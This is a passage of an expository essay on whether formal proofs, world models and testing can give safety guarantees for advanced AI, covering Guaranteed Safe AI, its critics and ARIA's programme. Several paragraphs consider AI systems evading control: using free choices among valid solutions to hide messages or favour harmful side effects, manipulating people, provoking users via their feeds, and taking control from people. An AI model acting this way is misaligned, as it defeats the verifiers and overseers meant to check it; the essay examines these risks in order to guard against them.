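Independence is the weak point here. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier essay on the same work, gives an example in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with standard deviation 2, but only when V lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range the score is perfectly accurate. This judge makes fewer errors than one who makes them everywhere, yet searching for plans with ever higher scores eventually gives worse results. With errors everywhere, the expected V is U/5 and keeps rising, whereas here the plans with the highest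 scores are nearly all mediocre ones with large errors. The essay gives the limit of the expected V as 0. The correct limit is 1, the top of the range where errors occur, but either way more searching soon stops helping.

A comment on the essay goes further and doubts that an expert's errors in judging proposals should be modeled as independent noise. An expert who reads a proposal can usually judge how good it is, but not if it contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The errors would then be largest for the proposals that a powerful system might write to win approval.

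A later theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw, described in the discussion of the essay, shows that a different penalty can help. It limits how far the score can depart from the true value if the two are sufficiently correlated on the original model's behaviour and the new system stays close to that model by a stricter measure of distance. But staying that close means the new system can't be vastly more likely than the original to do any particular thing, so the original has to be quite capable already.

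### Values about things nobody observes

In all these calculations, V is a number that exists, even if nobody can measure it. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what V would be a function of, and he calls this question the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

He imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world equal to a peaceful one. If mass graves appear in some pictures, it is probably because reporters found them, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

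The obvious correction is that the AI should pursue what the person values and ignore what they merely believe about it. But people's values concern things that they infer and don't observe directly, such as trees, other people and happiness. Statisticians call these latent variables. Wentworth models a person as choosing the action that maximises

E[u(X) | action],

where X stands for the latent variables in the person's own picture of the world and the expectation uses that picture too. Some of these variables may match nothing in reality. A person who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to think they are, and there is no fact about ghosts for an AI to act on.

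An AI that adopts the person's picture of the world will also adopt the mistakes in that picture. If the AI uses a more accurate picture, that picture may contain nothing that corresponds to X, and then u has no inputs. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, if any, the person's variables refer to, and to define "refer to" precisely enough for an AI to use.

A verifier can check a property only if its world model has variables for that property. The rule that a car must keep two metres from any object needs variables for the positions of objects, which engineers can supply. "The patients are better off" needs a variable for being better off, and a world model might predict every molecule in a hospital correctly without containing one. Better physics would make the model less likely to be wrong about the world, but it would not reduce the chance that the specification misses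 the harm.

Wentworth doesn't think the problem is hopeless. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and looking at one tree is a good way to learn about others. He expects that even an alien with a very different picture of the world would recognise the pattern. Whether "better off" or "deceived" refers to a pattern as definite is much less clear.

### Harming nothing else

Perhaps a developer could give up on specifying what people want and prove only that the system does no harm. Programmers already prove similar things, such as that a program controlling a machine never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time, or that no input can make a program write outside its own memory.

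But critics of verification for AI have pointed out that these proofs concern the program's own behaviour. Suppose that a program sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server in another country, and that together they trigger a bug in the server that nobody knows about. To rule this out, the specification would have to require that

for every other system Y, nothing the program does makes Y fail.

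The seL4 proof also allows for malicious programs, but it only has to show how seL4 responds to them, and its developers have seL4's code. A proof that the program harms nothing else has to show how Y responds, for every Y, and nobody has a list of all the systems in the world or of their undiscovered bugs. The proof is harder still when Y involves living things, as an ecosystem or an election does, because few people could even say what should count as "Y fails".

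Something like "harms nothing else" is achievable inside a single computer. In *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala describes isolation specifications, which require that a piece of software not interfere directly with its neighbours. The best known is memory safety, which requires a module to use only the memory it has permission to use. This works because the computer's designers decided how one module can affect another, and shared memory is the main route. Even inside a computer, though, there are other routes. A module can leak a secret through timing, which the seL4 model leaves out, or through its electrical emissions.

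A developer could forbid the program to contact any system outside an approved list. The proof would then be feasible, but the specification would be much too restrictive for a program that people want to use for research or business. The original question would also remain for the approved systems, because somebody has to know that the program can't harm them.

### Forbidden states instead of human preferences

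Ammann accepts much of this. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposals that Dalrymple and colleagues put forward, which would have AI systems act only through a verifier. She says that a safety specification needn't describe human preferences. It can list the states that a particular system must not enter, while a separate specification describes the task. Together they form what engineers call a reach-avoid problem:

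the system eventually reaches a state in G and never enters a state in B.

For an electricity grid, G might be the states in which supply meets demand, and B might be the states in which a line overheats. Engineers can write both down without deciding what makes a human life good. Ink & Switch, a research group, has published mathematical models of a gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks and a semiconductor factory as starting points for guarantees of this kind.

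Ammann gives an example from biology of replacing a vague specification with a narrow one. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This doesn't require simulating a whole body. The test is stricter than necessary, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it errs on the safe side.

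But it errs on the safe side only for the harm it describes. A virus that can't enter human cells could still destroy a wheat crop, and someone could insert a harmful sequence into a cell by other means. B contains only the dangers that somebody thought of, and a system searching hard for a way to reach G has no reason to avoid the rest. Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann quotes, objects that in an open world nobody can put exact bounds on what they don't know.

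One of her replies is to limit how much the system can choose. If 1,024 different schedules for the grid all meet the specification, an AI that picks among them makes a ten-bit choice, which it could use to hide a message or to favour a schedule with a harmful side effect. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer. This removes most of the AI's opportunity to exploit gaps in the specification, though the unique solution could still be harmful in a way that B omits. Many problems also have no unique solution unless somebody adds conditions, and those need checking too.

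Ammann thinks the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and where outcomes don't depend on what particular individuals do, such as power grids and supply chains. She argues that securing these would make society less vulnerable to unverified AI systems. She considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety, and she doesn't offer it as a way to give an advanced AI the right goals.

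Some people in the field have since narrowed their goals further. At the end of 2025 the newsletter *Progress in GSAI* changed its name to *Can we secure AI with formal methods*. Its author still liked the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues but saw more to gain from relatively easy and uncontroversial security work. The author also thought "guarantee" was the wrong word for one layer of protection among several.

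### Proving the whole stack at once

Chlipala is more hopeful about specifications. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, he draws on building verified systems to explain why a larger proof can leave fewer specifications to trust, even though a larger system might seem to need more specifications and so allow more mistakes.

Consider a program that runs on a processor. A proof about it needs a specification A of what the program should do, a definition L of the programming language, a definition M of the processor's instructions, and a description H of how the hardware's basic parts behave. The proof has three stages:

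1. If the language behaves as L describes, the program meets A.
2. If the processor behaves as M describes, the compiled code behaves as L describes.
3. If the hardware's parts behave as H describes, the processor behaves as M describes.

Together these prove that if H is right, the whole system meets A. The theorem no longer mentions L or M, although either may be as long as a book. Suppose the first stage assumes that reading the 101st item of a 100-item list safely returns a default value, while the compiler's developers assumed that anything may happen. Two teams working separately might never notice the mismatch, but in a single proof the stages don't fit together, and the checker rejects it. An error in L that the checker doesn't catch this way can't stop the system from meeting A, though it might affect some property that A leaves out.

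Chlipala and his collaborators have done this for an internet-connected lightbulb, with one proof that covers all the digital parts, including the processor. They did something similar for a garage-door opener's software. Chlipala notes that the first and last specifications still have to be right.

That is a large exception for AI. Removing the middle removes most of the risk in a lightbulb, where A is short and most of the complexity is in the middle, but if A is "acts as its overseers would want", most of the difficulty is in A. The garage door shows this on a small scale. Only the owner should be able to open it, but ownership is a legal and social fact. The specification therefore refers to whoever holds a secret digital key, and the proof is still valid when a thief has copied that key.

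Chlipala hopes that the top-level specification of an AI might not have to mention people at all. The AI would build its own models of people and prove that those models are useful for some larger goal, which would make them internal details like L and M. The specification would then not need a theory of human values. But somebody would have to state the larger goal and prove that a system which achieves it also treats people well, and that proof would require a definition of treating people well.

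### Learning values from people

Someone could object that none of this is necessary, because AI systems already learn things that nobody can define. Classifiers recognise stop signs without a mathematical definition of one. Perhaps a system could learn what people value from their choices, ratings and writings, and the developer could use the result as the specification.

A learned reward model is precise because it is a program, so a verifier can in principle prove that a plan scores above some threshold. But nobody can read the model and see whether it matches what people want, as they can with a 30-line specification. The score is a proxy, U = V + N, where V is what people want and N is the error. A proof that U is high therefore shows that V is high only if the error is small. The errors may be small for ordinary requests, which would help explain why training on human ratings works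 as well as it does. But a system that searches for the highest score will go where there are the fewest ratings.

Better data would reduce the errors but couldn't reveal all of a person's values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict most of their values from a small sample. Wentworth's example is the happiness of people one will never meet. If a person's actions don't affect those strangers, the actions can't reveal how much the person cares about them. This would be true even of a perfectly rational person, and theorems on preference inference show that allowing for irrationality makes the problem harder.

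Asking people directly fills some of these gaps, but their answers depend on what they understand. Wentworth considers having an AI describe its possible actions and asking people to rank the actions instead of pictures of worlds. People would have to predict the results of each action, and some actions might not fit their understanding of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit a medieval farmer's.

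The developer also still has to specify whose choices the system learns from, what it should do when people disagree, and what it may do to find out more. Chlipala worries that an AI that wants to learn people's preferences quickly might take over their social-media feeds to provoke them and watch how they react. The developer would have to set a rule against this before the system had learned that people object to it.

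## Assumptions about the world, and the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Even with a faithful specification, a developer would need to make assumptions about the world to prove anything about outcomes. Cryptographers have long dealt with this problem, because attackers look for whatever their assumptions leave out.

### Provable security

In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme together with a proof of its security. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a 2013 article from a research institute that works on AI alignment, uses his scheme to explain why "provably secure" promises less than it seems to. The user picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret, and publishes their product n. Anyone can then encrypt a message m, written as a number, by calculating

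c = m² mod n,

the remainder after dividing m² by n. To decrypt c, someone has to find a square root of it in this arithmetic, which is easy with the two primes. Rabin proved that without them it is as hard as factoring n, because any fast method of decryption would also give a fast method of factoring. For n = 77, the argument goes like this:

1. Pick a number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
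2. Ask the decryption method for a square root of 23. There are four: 10, 32, 45 and 67.
3. The method has no information about which of these was the starting number, so half the time it returns 32 or 45. Suppose it returns 45.
4. Subtract the starting number to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, which is one of the secret primes.

So the scheme is secure if factoring is hard. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, though, and the argument also assumes that the attacker has to find square roots without help. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the user into decrypting a number of the attacker's choosing. The attacker could then send 23, receive 45, and work out the primes by the steps above, using the user in place of the decryption method. Rabin's theorem was still true, but it didn't cover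 an attacker who could get the user to decrypt numbers.

MIRI gives several similar cases. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA encryption by studying the error messages returned after failed attempts. Others have broken systems by measuring a computer's power use or radiation. In another case, the proof itself was wrong. The inventors of a digital signature scheme published a four-page security proof in 2007, and two years later other researchers showed that the scheme was easy to break. A proof assistant would probably have caught that error, but it would rightly have accepted Rabin's theorem.

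MIRI's advice for advanced AI was that "if we prove it correct, it might work", and that without a proof it definitely wouldn't. The examples from cryptography support the first claim, but the article gives little evidence for the second, which is much stronger.

### The 1960 false alarm

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes a bad assumption in a far more dangerous system. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States, because the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back to earth. The officers who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

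Smith concludes that proving the program correct wouldn't have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof compares a program with a specification. The designers would have based both on the same model of the sky, and they hadn't thought of the moon. Mathematicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but Smith says there is no theory of how a model relates to the world. He therefore wants computer scientists to describe these proofs as showing "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". Simulation doesn't help either, because programmers build the simulation from the same model.

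More ordinary systems fail in the same way. Some traffic lights detect waiting vehicles by the metal in them, so a cyclist may wait at a red light for a long time. Smith also saw a light change while a tractor was only halfway across the junction, because the designers had assumed that vehicles move faster.

Smith's general argument is that every model has to leave things out, or nobody could reason with it, but actions take place in the whole world, including the parts the model omits. This is true, but it doesn't follow that every model leaves out something important. He accepts that some areas, such as warehouse stocks and the flight paths of planes approaching an airport, are regular enough to model fairly well. For nuclear weapons, he suggested treaties that would slow the systems down, giving people time to notice when the model is wrong, as they did in 1960.

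The safety engineer Nancy Leveson later made a similar point about proofs but blamed the requirements, writing in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". The false alarm could support either view. The designers could have added the moon to their model or required the system to ignore any echo from the moon's position, but someone would have had to think of the moon first.

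### A valid proof and a failed guarantee

A small example shows exactly what goes wrong. Let x be the number of degrees by which a server room is above or below its target temperature. Every minute the cooling system removes a tenth of the difference, while the weather, the computers and people opening doors add a disturbance w:

x(t + 1) = 0.9x(t) + w, with |w| at most 0.5.

The computers fail if the room is ever more than 5 degrees from the target. This can't happen if the room starts within 5 degrees, because

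if |x(t)| ≤ 5, then |x(t + 1)| ≤ 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5.

Suppose a heatwave raises w to 0.6. A room that is 5 degrees too warm will be 5.1 degrees too warm a minute later. Even a room that starts exactly on target will be 4.999 degrees too warm after 17 minutes and 5.099 after 18. The proof is still valid because it only covers cases where |w| is at most 0.5, so a thermometer would reveal the problem but a better proof checker would not.

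The engineers could have assumed a larger disturbance. If |w| is at most W, the same argument shows the room stays within 10W degrees of the target. Engineers who don't know the true limit, but are sure it is below 0.8, can assume 0.8 and prove that the room stays within 8 degrees. Their model is an over-approximation, which means it allows temperatures that the real room will never reach, and the proof covers those too.

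If the computers can tolerate a drift of 8 degrees, this caution does no harm. If they fail at 5, the engineers have to measure the disturbance more precisely or buy a stronger cooling system. The engineers' assumption about the cooling also has to be right. If the system wears out and removes only a twentieth of the difference between the room's temperature and its target each minute, the room can drift up to 10 degrees from the target even with |w| at most 0.5.

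### What Guaranteed Safe AI asks for

Guaranteed Safe AI is a proposal to give powerful AI systems guarantees of this conditional kind. Dalrymple and colleagues define such a system as one with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, which people should ideally decide together. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification, and over-approximate where it can. The verifier should produce a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof that a violation is impossible or an upper limit on its probability. Where neither is feasible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate that becomes more reliable with more computing time.

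Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system itself. The system might propose a schedule for a power grid along with a proof that the schedule is safe, and the verifier would check the proof. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can reason about the weights of a large model. She considers this irrelevant because the guarantees concern what happens in the world model when someone carries out the AI's proposal.

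Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Part | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
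| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: plain language that an opaque AI system interprets | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks recognise some of the concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. But even a level-9 verifier can't make up for a poor world model. If the world model is a level-1 simulator, the verifier can only prove a limit on how often the system fails in that simulator. At level 5 on the world-model scale, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. The sorting program is close to this, since its specification concerns only the input and the output.

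A single system can also mix levels. Engineers might model a sensor very rigorously and the people around it much less so. Engineers already write world models by hand for planes and some self-driving cars. In more complicated areas, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the models as readable programs for experts to inspect, or that AI could learn many possible theories from data and weigh them by how well they fit that data (Yoshua Bengio has a proposal of this kind). The most ambitious suggestion is to derive the models from physics. Physics isn't finished, but its best theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and the specification could require the system to stay within those conditions. The main obstacle is the enormous amount of computation this would take.

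Human beings are harder to model than sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They propose listing a range of things a person might do, without probabilities, and having the verifier check all of them. For example, a self-driving car's model could allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to two metres per second. After half a second, the pedestrian will be within one metre of where they started, but checking only that far ahead may leave the car no time to brake. After five seconds, they could be anywhere within ten metres, and a car that had to avoid that whole area could hardly drive along a street.

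Partly for this reason, the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal also suggests deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. This makes each proof easier, but it doesn't by itself make the system safer in the long run, because the chance that the world model is wrong at some step grows just as fast over many short periods as over one long one. Shorter periods help if people use the time between them to compare the model with new data and correct it.

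### The claim that proof is the only path

A year before that paper, Tegmark and Omohundro made stronger claims in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They wrote that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems", and argued that proof is the only path to controlling an AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. In their plan, AI would discover useful algorithms, and people would then run only ordinary programs, generally not neural networks, that carry proofs of their own safety. Special hardware would block all other programs and delete its secret keys if somebody tampered with it.

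To argue that this is the only path, they use Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every world that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. (His result that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency is a different theorem.) If a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

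The server room example shows a gap in this argument. Suppose the engineers cautiously assume that |w| can be as large as 0.6. They then have no proof that the room stays within 5 degrees, and there is a run, with w at 0.6 every minute, in which it doesn't. But if the real disturbance never exceeds 0.5, and no attacker can increase it, nobody can make that run happen. When there is no proof, the theorem implies only that a violation occurs in some world that fits the assumptions, which may not be ours. And if the engineers do have a proof, because they assumed 0.5, it doesn't cover an attacker who pushes the disturbance above 0.5 by bringing in a heater.

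The argument works better for a computer whose states and operations people know completely, because a model of it leaves out very little. The hardware can still behave differently from the model, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list bounding the errors of hardware models as an unsolved problem.

Both of them also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which likewise argues that its approach is necessary but allows for uncertain world models and probabilistic guarantees. Ammann makes a still weaker claim, arguing only that the approach deserves serious investment. She doesn't predict that it will succeed or present it as a solution to every risk from AI.

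### Can anyone write a good enough world model?

Critics doubt even the weaker claims. They point out that formal verification works on systems with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use. They often cite the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software would run without certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the craft would land safely. By the critics' figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so flawless software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

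Critics also think the necessary measurements are out of reach. To predict what a system will do in the world, a prover needs the world's initial state as well as its rules. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes, enough to fill more than a thousand ordinary hard drives.

Ammann replies that a world model can be true without being exact. A model in which a temperature stays below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Such a model needs neither complete rules nor complete measurements. This is true of the server room, where the proof works for any starting temperature within 5 degrees of the target. The cooling also makes the starting temperature matter less over time. Two rooms that start 4 degrees apart and have the same disturbances will be less than 0.2 degrees apart after half an hour.

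In other systems, small errors grow. If an error of a thousandth doubles at every step, it exceeds 1 after ten steps. A model that allowed for this error would soon have to allow for almost anything, so it would be true but useless for proving safety. Ammann accepts that the approach is unsuitable where such chaotic dynamics dominate. The reply about measurements therefore works only for some systems, and people have to find out whether theirs is one of them.

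One of Ammann's own examples shows how a model can be useful without supporting a guarantee. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the researchers approximated with three extra springs. The robot was good enough to beat most human players. As Ammann notes, nobody had proved how far the springs could differ from the rubber, so the simulation wasn't a proven over-approximation. That does no harm in table tennis, but a safety proof would need a bound on the difference.

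Her remedy for such errors is a runtime monitor, a program that checks whether what happens is within what the model allows and, if it isn't, switches to a simpler and more cautious backup. In the server room, the monitor can calculate w from two successive temperature readings. Suppose the room is 4 degrees too warm when w first reaches 0.6. The next reading is 4.2, which shows that an assumption has failed. A backup cooler that halves the difference every minute then brings the room down to 2.7. If the room had already been at 5 degrees, it would have reached 5.1 before the monitor could do anything. Monitoring therefore works if the warning comes before the harm and the backup is strong enough.

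Engineers can build a controller around this idea. It checks a couple of steps ahead that the backup could still rescue the system, and switches to the backup if it soon couldn't. Engineers then don't have to prove that the advanced AI controller will always be safe, but they still need a proof for the backup. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the backup a smaller specification and weaker assumptions, so that it still works in conditions the main system wasn't designed for.

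In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring but thinks it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a fair objection to anyone who presents the guarantee as unconditional. It is less convincing against Ammann, whose guarantees depend on assumptions that can fail, because monitoring can detect when one has failed.

His original objection, that the proof only moves the problem to the world model, is better. In his talk he said he would rather see people study the threats directly, by asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

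Every approach relies on assumptions, and under the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal they are at least written down. This is the usual answer to doubts about the proposal's assumptions, but it doesn't make them any more likely to hold.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system could take control from people, an accurate enough world model must be possible, because the system would need one to make complicated plans that reliably work. But the system might need only one way to take control, and might be able to change its plans along the way, while the people guaranteeing safety have to think of every way it could succeed. The system's knowledge may also be of a kind that nobody can write down and audit.

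The hardest case is an AI system that talks to people. One reader asked Ammann for a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another reader, building on her proposal to limit how much information an AI can pass on, suggested assuming that nobody can be manipulated by fewer than N bits. If each use of the system revealed one bit, people could safely use it fewer than N times. This is an over-approximation, but nobody knows a safe value of N. A system that could answer only a few yes-or-no questions would also be of little use to most people.

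### Proving that DNA is safe

The two sides have argued most concretely about DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA to order and could let somebody build a dangerous virus. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI for designing biological molecules would not make a design unless it was "provably safe for humans", and that the synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety.

Hatfield-Dodds called this a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists haven't identified all the DNA and RNA in the human body. Other critics argued that predicting the effects of a new virus would mean simulating a whole body of 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

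Defenders of the idea answered by changing what the proof has to show.

| Proposal | What the proof would show | What people would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | The design is safe for humans | A model of human biology |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | The risk from a sequence is below a cautious limit | A model of how molecules cause disease |
| Ammann | No protein of the virus lets it into a human cell | A model of proteins and cell membranes, and the claim that a virus that can't enter cells is harmless |
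| Omohundro's later account | The machine makes only sequences on an approved list | The list, and the machine's hardware |

Ammann's version requires modelling only a patch of cell membrane, about 100 nanometres in radius, for each pair of proteins. Because her test would also flag many useful drugs, she suggests developing an antibody against each flagged protein and refusing to make a protein only if no antibody works against it. She acknowledges that all this is too hard at present.

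The proposal as Omohundro describes it, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, is much easier to put into practice. He writes that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic way to decide which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would list the safe sequences, and the proof would show that no AI could make the machine produce any others. The original wording about designs "provably safe for humans" suggests more than this, so Hatfield-Dodds's reading was reasonable.

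With a list, the proof needs no biology. A simple program can check whether a sequence is on the list, and the remaining difficulty is to protect the machine from tampering. The board would instead need biology to decide which sequences to approve. There are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences of just 30 letters, so the board could approve only a tiny fraction, and the machine would refuse most of the new sequences that researchers want. The board would also have to consider whether someone could join several harmless sequences into a harmful one.

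This supports Hatfield-Dodds's view that the problem has only moved, but moving it can still be worthwhile. Today a machine may make whatever its user asks for. With the list, an attacker would have to deceive a board of experts or defeat the hardware, and either may be harder than placing an order.

The buyer of such a machine would also need evidence that the proof applies to that particular machine and that nobody has added a hidden way around the check. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a device. These help only if the hardware resists tampering, which is another assumption about the physical world.

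### How ARIA's programme changed

In the same exchange, Hatfield-Dodds called Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair to a proposal less than a year old, and expected the projects funded by ARIA to test it. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, began in mid-2024 and ends in 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would help persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper", which would check a proof before allowing any action.

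The programme has since changed. ARIA had invited applications, due by 1 October 2025, for a single £18 million grant to develop the machine learning that the plan required, but it cancelled the grant close to the deadline. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs.

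ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. According to the programme's page, published by the team that Ammann now leads in Dalrymple's place, it did so because AI progress had disproved one of the original plan's assumptions about the world. The plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case verified applications could have been a safer way for the public to benefit from it.

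In the revised thesis published in May 2026, Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore plans tools to help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Critics had predicted that AI would help more with proofs than with models and specifications, and the two sides now largely agree about where the remaining work is.

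Dalrymple's reasons for the move to cybersecurity were that cyberattacks are an urgent threat and that results come faster in software, so the move doesn't show that the critics were right about physical world models. But it does postpone the test that would settle whether they were. People designed computers and networks, so these are much easier to model than a hospital or an ecosystem, and success with them would be little evidence that anyone can write a sound and useful model of a physical system like those.

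Some work on physical systems continues. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and is now working with companies to build and test AI tools for them. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are to produce a language in which people can "soundly over approximate" many kinds of system. People could use it to write world models, but somebody will still have to show that a particular model is true. For subjects with uncertain causes, such as climate and epidemics, Ammann's thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, much as Smith recommended in 1985.

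The cybersecurity projects will face a more direct test of their assumptions. ARIA's call for proposals has one track for teams that build and verify critical software and another for teams that attack it. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each building team and a final application date of 31 October 2026. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that are now used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The attackers will use AI tools, and like Rivest in his attack on Rabin's scheme, they can exploit a false assumption even if the proof contains no mistake.

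## Statistical guarantees from testing

A developer can test a system without first writing a world model, by running the system in the world, or in something close to it, and counting how often it fails. This gives a statistical guarantee, a bound on the failure rate that is valid if certain assumptions about the tested cases hold. In the sum of four terms, ε is then a small positive number instead of zero, and the question is how small testing can make it.

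### The rule of three

Suppose a system has passed n tests without a failure. Let p be the probability that it fails any one test, and assume the tests are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another. The probability of n passes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, such a record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would require luck rarer than one in 20. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

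n × p ≈ ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 300 tests without a failure put the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 per cent. This means that a system with a true failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests. The probability that this particular system is below the bound also depends on what people had reason to believe before the tests, so it need not be 95 per cent.

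| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures that a billion actions could still bring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

If 100 million users each make ten requests of an AI system, it takes a billion actions. Three million test trials without a failure would still be consistent with about 1,000 failures among those requests. A single failure during testing raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials.

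Regulators require drug companies to apply the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Software researchers use the rule too. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to translate English descriptions into a formal engineering language. The system reached error-free output, by its own conformance checks, in all 604 trials, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5 per cent on its failure rate. That bound applies only to the mix of prompts and models used in the trials.

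### Aircraft software and a million years of testing

Aircraft engineers need much lower failure rates than these. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once every ten billion hours, so waiting for one failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Meeting the 95 per cent standard would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

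Running the tests faster than real time sometimes helps. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.3 years. But a flight-control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so tests of that length would run no faster than real time. AI developers can often speed up tests with a simulator, but the result describes the system's behaviour in the simulator, which is a world model that somebody has to validate.

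The requirement isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even with only one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

They also asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect if that person began with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is

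t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in 1,000. Other evidence, such as the developer's past successes, can justify more confidence. But Littlewood and Strigini show that anyone who expects a million hours of safe operation after only 1,000 hours of testing more or less has to have believed it before the test started.

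Engineers have tried to get around the limit by having separate teams write three versions of a program, which then vote on each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers can check a failure rate of one in a million with about three million tests of each version, whereas checking three in a trillion directly would take about a trillion tests. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers get the same ones wrong. So to show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to test the combined system for as long as before.

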